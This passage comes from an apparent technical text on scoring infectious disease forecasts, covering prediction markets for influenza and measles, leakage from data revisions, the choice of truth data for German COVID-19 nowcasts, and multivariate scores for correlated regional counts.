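ARIMA had the better logarithmic score in two of the four seasons, and the historical forecast's average lead of 0.02 could easily be due to chance. The method of calculation can change the score by more than that. For one set of hhh4 simulations of the first season, the mean logarithmic score in HIDDA.forecasting was 9.28 when calculated by smoothing the simulated counts and 9.19 when calculated by averaging the negative binomial probabilities. It is safer to conclude that none of the more elaborate methods clearly beat a summary of past winters. Anyone who offers a forecast for the whole season should have to show that it beats such a summary.

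### Prediction markets for influenza and measles

People can draw on information that statistical models don't have, such as news reports and local knowledge. In *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* (2025), experts and models did about equally well overall, although the experts were slightly too inclined to predict that a small number of cases would persist. A prediction market gathers such judgements by letting people bet on the outcome. Dudley and Magdaleno tested markets for two diseases in the United States on the betting platform Polymarket in *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (2026).

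In the influenza markets, traders bet on the cumulative rate of hospital admissions per 100,000 people in a given week. Each contract paid out if the official rate fell within a particular range. Dudley and Magdaleno rescaled the prices to sum to one and treated them as the probabilities of the ranges.

In the measles markets, traders bet on the cumulative number of cases at the end of a month. Each contract paid out if there were at least N cases, so the difference between two neighbouring prices gives the probability of the bin between them. If contracts for at least 1,000, 1,200 and 1,400 cases cost 90, 60 and 20 cents per dollar paid out, the implied probabilities are 10% for fewer than 1,000 cases, 30% for 1,000–1,199, 40% for 1,200–1,399 and 20% for 1,400 or more.

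Dudley and Magdaleno scored the binned forecasts with the Brier score, the logarithmic score and the CRPS. For influenza, they compared the markets with forecasts submitted to CDC's FluSight, after converting those forecasts from quantiles of weekly admissions into the same bins. Measles has no comparable hub, so they compared those markets with an ARIMA model fitted to past case counts.

Sixteen weekly influenza markets between January and May 2026 had a mean Brier score of 0.154 and a mean logarithmic score of 0.243. The FluSight ensemble did better on all three scores, and most individual FluSight models also did better than the markets. The paper's text puts the markets at the 17th percentile on both the Brier and the logarithmic score, but a figure caption gives the 14th and the 23rd. A logarithmic score of 0.243 corresponds to a typical probability of 78% for the correct bin, so the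 market forecasts were informative, but the question was fairly easy.

A weaker forecast can still improve a stronger one if it contains different information. Dudley and Magdaleno tested this by mixing the ensemble's probabilities with the markets' and finding the weights that gave the best score. Under the Brier and logarithmic scores, the best weight for the markets was zero. This is quite convincing, because they chose the weights on the same 16 events that they scored, which should have made a weight above zero more likely. Under the CRPS, the best weight for the markets was 18%, but it improved the score only from 1.885 to 1.873.

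For measles, the ARIMA model beat the markets on every score in each month from January to April 2026. Its mean logarithmic score was about 34% better. Traders could have fitted the same model to the same past counts, so the prices did not reflect all the available information.

Low trading volume is a likely reason. Traders staked about $15,000 to $25,000 in an average week, compared with about $3.7 billion on the 2024 US presidential election. Traders in the first influenza market also placed 7.8% of the probability on values below the cumulative rate already reported. Removing that probability and rescaling the rest would have improved the market's logarithmic score by 0.08. The share fell to between 0.8% and 2.5% in the next three weeks, so this mistake explains little of the later gap.

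Averaging each market's score over its whole lifetime was less favourable to the markets than Dudley and Magdaleno suggest. They argue that it gave the markets an advantage because late prices could reflect newer data, but the average also includes early prices, which traders may have set before the competing forecasters submitted their forecasts. Comparing the forecasts with the market price at the submission deadline would remove this difference in timing. The study covers one platform and less than a year of data, so it also can't show how busier markets would perform.

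### What forecasters could see at the time

Dudley and Magdaleno matched the measles prices at each moment with the case counts CDC had published by then. Many retrospective studies give their models the revised counts, which nobody had when the competing forecasts were due.

Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, show how large the advantage of using final data can be. They re-examined a study in *Nature* by Aygün and colleagues, whose AI system writes and improves forecasting software. In a retrospective test on US COVID-19 admissions in 2024–25, the system used the final data, while the forecasters in the CDC hub's ensemble had used the data available each week. The system's forecasts had a mean WIS of 25.9, an 11% improvement on the ensemble's 29.1.

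Bracher and Funk grouped the forecasts by how much the last available count later changed. A relative WIS below 1 means the AI system did better than the ensemble.

| Later change in the last count | Share of forecasts | Relative WIS |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10–25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| Over 25% | 18% | 0.69 |

The nine combinations of state and week with the largest absolute revisions, out of 1,430, accounted for 20% of the total difference. Bracher and Funk conclude that the leak explains almost all of the improvement. The table supports this for most of the improvement, but the system was still about 6% better where the last count changed by no more than 10%. When they grouped by the absolute size of the revision instead, the advantage was only 2% for changes of up to ten admissions. The following season, a revised version of the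 system submitted its forecasts in real time, so this leak was not possible, and it came first for all three diseases in the hubs.

Forecasters working in real time cannot avoid the problem. *Real-time analysis of the diphtheria outbreak in forcibly displaced Myanmar nationals* describes a model of an outbreak in Bangladesh. Using the data available on 12 December 2017, the model predicted that cases in one camp would peak a week later at 303 a day, with a 95% interval of 122 to 599. The epidemic had already peaked on 10 December, though the data did not yet show it, and the camp had 54 cases on the predicted day.

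How much data revisions matter depends on the disease and the reporting system. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* reports that officials revised some COVID-19 admissions figures several times but changed the influenza and RSV figures for any given date at most once. The 95% intervals for RSV forecasts four weeks ahead contained 98.2% of the observations. The excess over 95% may be due only to the low counts, which came from a regional programme.

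### Which figure should count as the truth

Assessors also have to decide which version of the data to score against. Wolffram, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany*, found that this decision can change which model scores best. They compared eight nowcasting models, which estimate what the count for today or a recent day will be once all the reports are in.

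The German count was unusually slow to become complete. It covered people who tested positive within a seven-day period and later went into hospital, listed by the date the health authority registered the test. *Post-processing and weighted combination of infectious disease nowcasts* points out that listing them by that date adds the wait between registration and admission to the usual reporting delay. The figure published on the day itself contained only 50–60% of the eventual total. After two weeks it contained about 85%, and after 70 days more than 3% was still missing.

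Wolffram and colleagues announced in advance that they would score the nowcasts against the data published on 8 August 2022. Nationally, a model called ILM performed best, reducing the error of the uncorrected figures by about 90%, compared with about 80% for most of the others. ILM allowed for delays of up to 84 days, whereas most teams had assumed that almost no data would arrive after about 40 days.

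They then recalculated the scores with other definitions:

| Truth | Time allowed for late reports: first day of study | Last day of study | Best nationally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data of 8 August 2022 | 259 days | 100 days | ILM |
| Data of 31 December 2022 | 404 days | 246 days | ILM, by more |
| Reports arriving within 40 days | 40 days | 40 days | Ensembles |

Each later version of the data added more patients, which worsened the scores of most models because their nowcasts were already too low. ILM tended to predict too many patients, so later data at first improved its score. Its advantage disappeared with a 40-day limit on reporting delays. For this comparison, Wolffram and colleagues used a version of ILM with a maximum delay of 42 days. It did about as well as the other models, and the combined nowcasts scored best. Coverage also improved, because much of the apparent overconfidence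 came from disagreement about how long to wait for reports.

Another drawback of a fixed publication date is that it gives early days more time for corrections than late ones. Wolffram and colleagues now think a fixed delay for every day might have been better. They add that patients who appear very late in the data may have entered hospital long after their positive test, often for some other reason, so counting them may add little information about the current burden of COVID-19.

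Forecasts can also be scored against the first published figure. The German authorities used this figure for their legal thresholds of 3, 6 and 9 per 100,000 people because it is simple and nobody can dispute it later. But when first published, it included more than 75% of the eventual total in Bremen and less than 50% in Saxony. A first figure of 3 therefore meant a final figure below 4 in Bremen and above 6 in Saxony. A forecaster scored against the first figure would have to predict reporting delays as well as the disease.

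Scores for the same nowcasts are not comparable if the assessors used different true values. *On the assessment of the ability of measurements, nowcasts, and forecasts* reanalyses the German nowcasts but takes its true values from the data as of 8 February 2024, a year and a half later than the version the teams were trying to predict.

For most purposes, forecasts are best scored against the count after a fixed delay that the organisers announce in advance, long enough for most reports to arrive but short enough for the count to be relevant to decisions. Assessors can repeat the scoring with a longer delay to see whether the ranking holds. This check is worthwhile even where revisions are tiny in absolute terms. In a district with a Poisson forecast of mean 0.6, one late report that changes a zero to a one raises the logarithmic score for that week from 0.60 to 1.11.

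## Forecasting many regions, age groups or weeks together

Health ministries often need a forecast of a total, such as cases in the whole country or admissions over the next month. Separate forecasts for each region or week, however good, are not enough to produce one, because the range of likely totals also depends on whether the counts tend to be high together.

### Why good local forecasts can give a bad total

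Suppose a hospital serves two districts, and each has a correct forecast of next week's admissions, a negative binomial distribution with mean 4 and r = 2. The expected total is 8, and its variance is

Var(Y₁ + Y₂) = σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂

where ρ is the correlation between the two counts. If the counts are independent, the variance is 12 + 12 = 24. But a negative binomial count is a Poisson count with a moving mean, and the two means may move together, for instance because the districts share the same weather and school holidays. If the two means are always equal, the covariance ρσ₁σ₂ is the variance of the moving mean, 4²/2 = 8. The correlation is then 0.67 and the variance of the total is 40.

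| Total for both districts | Independent | Shared moving mean |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 24 | 40 |
| No admissions | 1.2% | 4.0% |
| More than 17 admissions | 4.6% | 8.3% |
| 95% quantile | 17 | 20 |

A hospital that ignores the correlation would provide 17 beds when it needs 20. Adding the districts' 95% quantiles gives 11 + 11 = 22 beds, which is too many. If the correlation ρ is negative, perhaps because a full hospital sends patients to another, assuming independence overestimates the variance of the total.

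Small correlations matter more when there are many regions. For n equally variable counts with the same correlation between every pair, the variance of the total is

nσ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With 47 regions and a pairwise correlation of only 0.02, the variance of the total is 1.92 times what it would be if the regions were independent. A 95% interval that assumes independence would cover the total about 84% of the time.

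Dependence between weeks matters in the same way. If the chance of exceeding a hospital's capacity is 10% in each of the next three weeks, the chance of exceeding it in all three is 0.1% if the weeks are independent, but 10% if exceeding it in one week always means exceeding it in the other two. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025) makes the general point that a forecast with the wrong dependence over time can give good intervals for single weeks but be misleading about how long a threshold will be exceeded.

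Scores for single counts cannot detect such errors, as *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) notes. If the simulated paths cover all the regions, an assessor can score the total across regions like any other count, but assessing the whole set of counts requires a multivariate score.

### The multivariate DSS

The Dawid-Sebastiani score extends naturally to several counts. Let y be the list of d observed counts, μ the list of forecast means, and Σ the forecast covariance matrix, which has the variances on its diagonal and the covariances elsewhere. The score is

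mDSS = log|Σ| + (y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ)

where |Σ| is the determinant of the matrix. The first term is the log determinant sharpness, which is lower for more concentrated forecasts. The second measures how far the observed counts are from their means, allowing for the spread and correlation in the forecast. Held and Meyer divide both by 2d to keep the numbers small.

For two counts, |Σ| = σ₁²σ₂²(1 − ρ²). In the hospital example, this is 144 under independence and 80 with a shared moving mean. The correlated forecast is therefore sharper, even though its total is more uncertain, because knowing one count narrows down the other. These are the undivided scores for two possible outcomes:

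| | Independent forecast | Correlated forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness term | 4.97 | 4.38 |
| Score if 9 and 9 cases occur | 9.14 | 6.88 |
| Score if 9 and 0 cases occur | 8.39 | 14.53 |

The correlated forecast does better when both counts are high and much worse when they move in opposite directions. If the correlation is real, ignoring it raises the expected score by −log(1 − ρ²), which is 0.59 here and grows without limit as ρ approaches 1.

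Like the DSS for a single count, this score is proper but not strictly proper. Two forecasts with the same means, variances and covariances get the same score, even if they assign different probabilities to a large outbreak in every region at once. The logarithmic score would distinguish them, but calculating it requires the joint probability of the exact combination of counts that occurred. With many regions, probably no simulated path will match that combination.

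Held and Meyer warn that the multivariate DSS can also be unstable when Σ is estimated from simulations. A year of weekly counts for six age groups has 6 × 52 = 312 dimensions, so Σ has 48,828 distinct entries. With 312 or fewer simulated years, the estimated matrix has a determinant of zero and no inverse, so the assessor cannot calculate the score. The same happens if one region has zero cases in every simulation. Even with 1,000 simulations of roughly normal counts, the second term is about 46% too large on average, while the sharpness term is too small. After division by 2d, the net error is about 0.14, which can easily exceed the difference between two competing models. This problem does not arise for hhh4, because Held and colleagues could calculate the means and covariances exactly.

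### The energy score

The energy score extends the RPS to several counts. If X and X′ are independent draws from the joint forecast, it is

ES = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖

where ‖ ‖ is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. For example, a simulated outcome of 4 and 4 cases is √50 = 7.1 away from an observed 9 and 9. With a single count, the formula gives the RPS. The energy score is strictly proper, according to *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* (2023), and it needs no matrix, so an assessor can calculate it directly from simulated paths. *Assessing probabilistic forecasts of multivariate quantities* (2008) adds that it is in the same unit as the observations, which here means cases.

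The energy score's main weakness is that it barely changes when a forecast gets the correlation wrong. Pinson and Tastu (2013), in *Discrimination ability of the Energy score*, studied pairs of normally distributed outcomes. When the two outcomes were perfectly correlated, a forecast that treated them as independent scored only about 7% worse than the ideal forecast. Getting both means wrong by 0.4 standard deviations would worsen the score by about as much. When the true correlation was 0.8, ignoring it worsened the score by less than 4%. At that same correlation, the difference in multivariate DSS between the ideal forecast and the one that ignores correlation would reach two standard errors after about ten independent forecasts.

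*Foundation Model Forecasts* suggests treating good single-count scores with a bad energy score as a sign that a forecast gets the dependence between counts wrong. Pinson and Tastu's results suggest that this sign would be easy to miss. The energy score also depends mostly on the regions with the most cases, because it measures distance in cases. The multivariate DSS avoids this problem by measuring each error relative to the forecast spread.

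In *Variogram-Based Proper Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts of Multivariate Quantities* (2015), Scheuerer and Hamill designed the variogram score to be more sensitive to dependence. For each pair of regions, it raises the gap between the observed counts to a chosen power, subtracts the forecast's average for the same quantity, and squares the result. With a power of 2, that average for the two districts is 24 if the forecast treats them as independent and 8 if it gives them a shared moving mean. If both districts report nine cases, the observed gap is zero and the scores are 576 and 64. Adding 100 cases to every forecast count leaves the score unchanged, so it should be used with another score.

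### Norovirus in Berlin

Held and Meyer used the multivariate DSS in a study of norovirus, a stomach infection, in Berlin. Their data covered 16,436 cases in six age groups, reported over five seasons from July 2011. People aged 65 and over made up just over half the cases.

The comparison covered four versions of hhh4, in which each age group's expected count depends on last week's counts in the groups it mixes with. One version assumed that age groups do not mix, and another that they all mix equally. The "reciprocal" version took its mixing rates from a German survey of daily contacts. The "power-adjusted" version raised the survey's contact matrix to a power estimated from the case counts. A power of 1 leaves the matrix unchanged, and a power of 0 means no mixing between age groups.

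Held and Meyer fitted the models to the first four seasons and tested them on the fifth, 2015/16. The DSS and logarithmic score in the table are averages over 312 one-week-ahead forecasts of single counts. The last three columns are for forecasts of the whole season, made before it began.

| Mixing | AIC, first four seasons | DSS | Log score | mDSS, weekly counts | mDSS, season totals | Sharpness, season totals |
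|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal | 6051 | 3.031 | 2.399 | 1.539 | 4.098 | 3.508 |
| Equal | 6132 | 3.093 | 2.420 | 1.564 | 4.205 | 3.393 |
| None | 6055 | 3.003 | 2.385 | 1.521 | 4.066 | 3.742 |
| Power-adjusted | 6035 | 3.012 | 2.391 | 1.527 | 4.071 | 3.638 |

The power-adjusted model fitted the past data best, but the model without mixing forecast the test season best on every score. Its lead was small, a total of about 1.9 in logarithmic score over the 312 forecasts. Held and Meyer also fitted the models to all five seasons and split the log-likelihood by season. The power-adjusted model's log-likelihood was higher than that of the model without mixing by 5.9 in 2011/12 and 4.2 in 2012/13. The two were almost equal in the next two seasons, and the model without mixing was ahead by 1.2 in 2015/16. The power-adjusted model would probably have scored better in the test season if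 that season had been more like 2011/12.

A single season is enough to identify a poor model. The equal-mixing model did worst on every score in 2015/16 and had the lowest log-likelihood in each of the five seasons. But one season cannot reliably rank two models that perform similarly, because all 312 forecasts come from the same winter and anything unusual about it affects many of them. A model can also predict well without representing infection between age groups, because last week's count in each group already includes people infected by other groups. The results therefore do not show that age groups rarely infect each other.

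The season-long forecasts provide even less evidence, since each multivariate score comes from a single forecast and a single outcome. For the season totals, the equal-mixing model gave the sharpest forecast but scored worst, because its forecast barely covered the observed count among people aged 65 and over. A simple forecast based on the sizes of the four previous seasons scored 4.084, better than both the equal-mixing and reciprocal models.

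### Four diseases in 47 Japanese prefectures

DeepNB-STAR, the neural network in *Deep Negative Binomial Autoregression for Sparse Spatio-Temporal Counts*, forecasts a much larger set of series. For each prefecture, it uses the season and recent counts from that prefecture, its five nearest neighbours and the whole country. It predicts the mean and size parameter r of a negative binomial distribution for the prefecture's next count. It treats the prefectures as independent given the past counts.

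Huang tested it on forecasts one to four weeks ahead for 677 weeks between 2012 and 2024, and mainly compared it with an ensemble of three Temporal Fusion Transformers, neural networks that forecast the quantiles for all four weeks directly. The table gives the mean WIS for both, and for a negative binomial regression.

| Disease | Counts of zero | DeepNB-STAR | Transformers | Regression | DeepNB-STAR's lead over transformers (95% interval) |
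|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syphilis | 45% | 0.5032 | 0.5073 | 0.5291 | 0.0040 (−0.0032 to 0.0106) |
| *E. coli* infection | 55% | 0.5936 | 0.5996 | 0.6034 | 0.0061 (−0.0008 to 0.0126) |
| Legionellosis | 59% | 0.2858 | 0.2877 | 0.2879 | 0.0018 (−0.0007 to 0.0043) |
| Amoebiasis | 78% | 0.1476 | 0.1490 | 0.1491 | 0.0014 (0.0006 to 0.0021) |

DeepNB-STAR's score was 0.6% to 1.0% below the transformers' for every disease, but the difference was distinguishable from zero only for amoebiasis. Amoebiasis was also the cleanest test, because Huang fixed the final model and chose the disease by a set rule before fitting anything to its data. Huang had developed the model on syphilis after a first version scored worse than the transformers there, and had tried earlier versions on the *E. coli* and legionellosis data. For legionellosis, a simpler early version scored 0.2841, better than the final one.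 The regression's score was within about 1% of DeepNB-STAR's for the two diseases with the most zeros, so a complex network seems to improve forecasts little there.

The forecasts for single prefectures were well calibrated. For syphilis one week ahead, the average predicted probability of no cases was 0.456, and 0.451 of the counts were zero. The national totals were another matter. Huang calculated their distribution exactly, by combining the 47 forecasts as if they were independent, and these 95% intervals covered far fewer weeks than they should have:

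| Disease | Coverage, all weeks | Holiday weeks | Other weeks | Average correlation between prefectures | Coverage after widening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syphilis | 83% | 41% | 87% | 0.024 | 92% |
| *E. coli* infection | 86% | 71% | 87% | 0.018 | 96% |
| Legionellosis | 81% | 84% | 80% | 0.029 | 93% |
| Amoebiasis | 92% | 75% | 94% | 0.009 | 95% |

Public holidays are one cause. In the 63 weeks that included New Year, Golden Week or the Obon festival, reporting fell across the country at the same time. Syphilis totals were below the interval in 56% of those weeks. Holidays do not explain the results for legionellosis, where coverage was slightly higher in holiday weeks than in other weeks.

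The other cause is that the prefectures' forecast errors are correlated. The correlation ρ is tiny, but with 47 prefectures it multiplies the variance of the national error by 1 + 46ρ, which is between 1.4 and 2.3. Outside holiday weeks, the actual variance was 1.3 to 3.2 times what the model implied. The two ranges match only roughly because the formula assumes that the prefectures' counts are equally variable, whereas Tokyo alone had 26% of the syphilis cases in 2022–24.

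Such correlations are almost impossible to see in any one pair of prefectures. With 677 weeks of data, the standard error of a single correlation is about 0.04, larger than any of the averages in the table. The effect is equally hard to see in local counts. If reporting fell by 10% everywhere, a prefecture that expects four cases would record 0.4 fewer, which nobody would notice. The national syphilis total, about 285 a week in 2024, would fall by about 28, which is more than the standard deviation of 17 for a Poisson count with that mean.

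### Repairing the joint forecast

Huang's simplest repair is to widen the national interval by an amount learned from past errors. Each week, the method averages the squared standardised errors of all earlier national forecasts and takes the square root. It then multiplies the distance from the mean to each end of the interval by this number, or by 1 if the number is below 1. The intervals became 1.2 to 1.5 times as wide and contained the national total in 92% to 96% of weeks. This is enough for a ministry that needs only the national total, but neighbouring prefectures that share hospitals need a different correction for their combined total.

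Holidays are easier to handle because forecasters know the dates in advance and can add them to the model. For unpredictable shocks, Huang suggests a common factor, a random term that raises or lowers all the prefectures' means together, much like the shared moving mean in the hospital example. Zens and Bijak used common factors to forecast asylum applications to EU countries. Each country has its own weight for each factor, so a shock can raise applications in one country and lower them in another. Their joint models often did better than separate models for each country, with the largest gains in the upper tail.

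If the local forecasts are already good, a copula can link them without changing them. For each simulated week, the forecaster:

1. draws one standard normal value per region, with the chosen correlations between regions;
2. converts each value z into a probability u, the chance that a standard normal variable is below z;
3. takes the u-quantile of each region's own forecast as its simulated count;
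4. adds up the counts.

Huang used a copula to simulate data for ten regions and then fitted a model that ignored the dependence between them. At copula correlations of 0, 0.5 and 0.9, the 95% intervals for single counts had coverage of about 97%, but coverage for the total was 95%, 61% and 49%. Huang also proved that the estimated means and sizes for single regions remain consistent despite the dependence, though they may need more weeks of data. A forecaster can therefore fit the local model first and add the dependence afterwards.

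A copula cannot correct local forecasts that are too narrow. In *CoCopula* (2026), a study of renewable energy in three US grid regions, adding up the forecasts for individual sites as if they were independent gave 90% intervals that covered only 13% to 26% of outcomes. A copula raised coverage substantially but left it well below 90%, partly because the intervals for individual sites already covered too few outcomes. Recalibrating the combined forecast then brought coverage closer to 90%.
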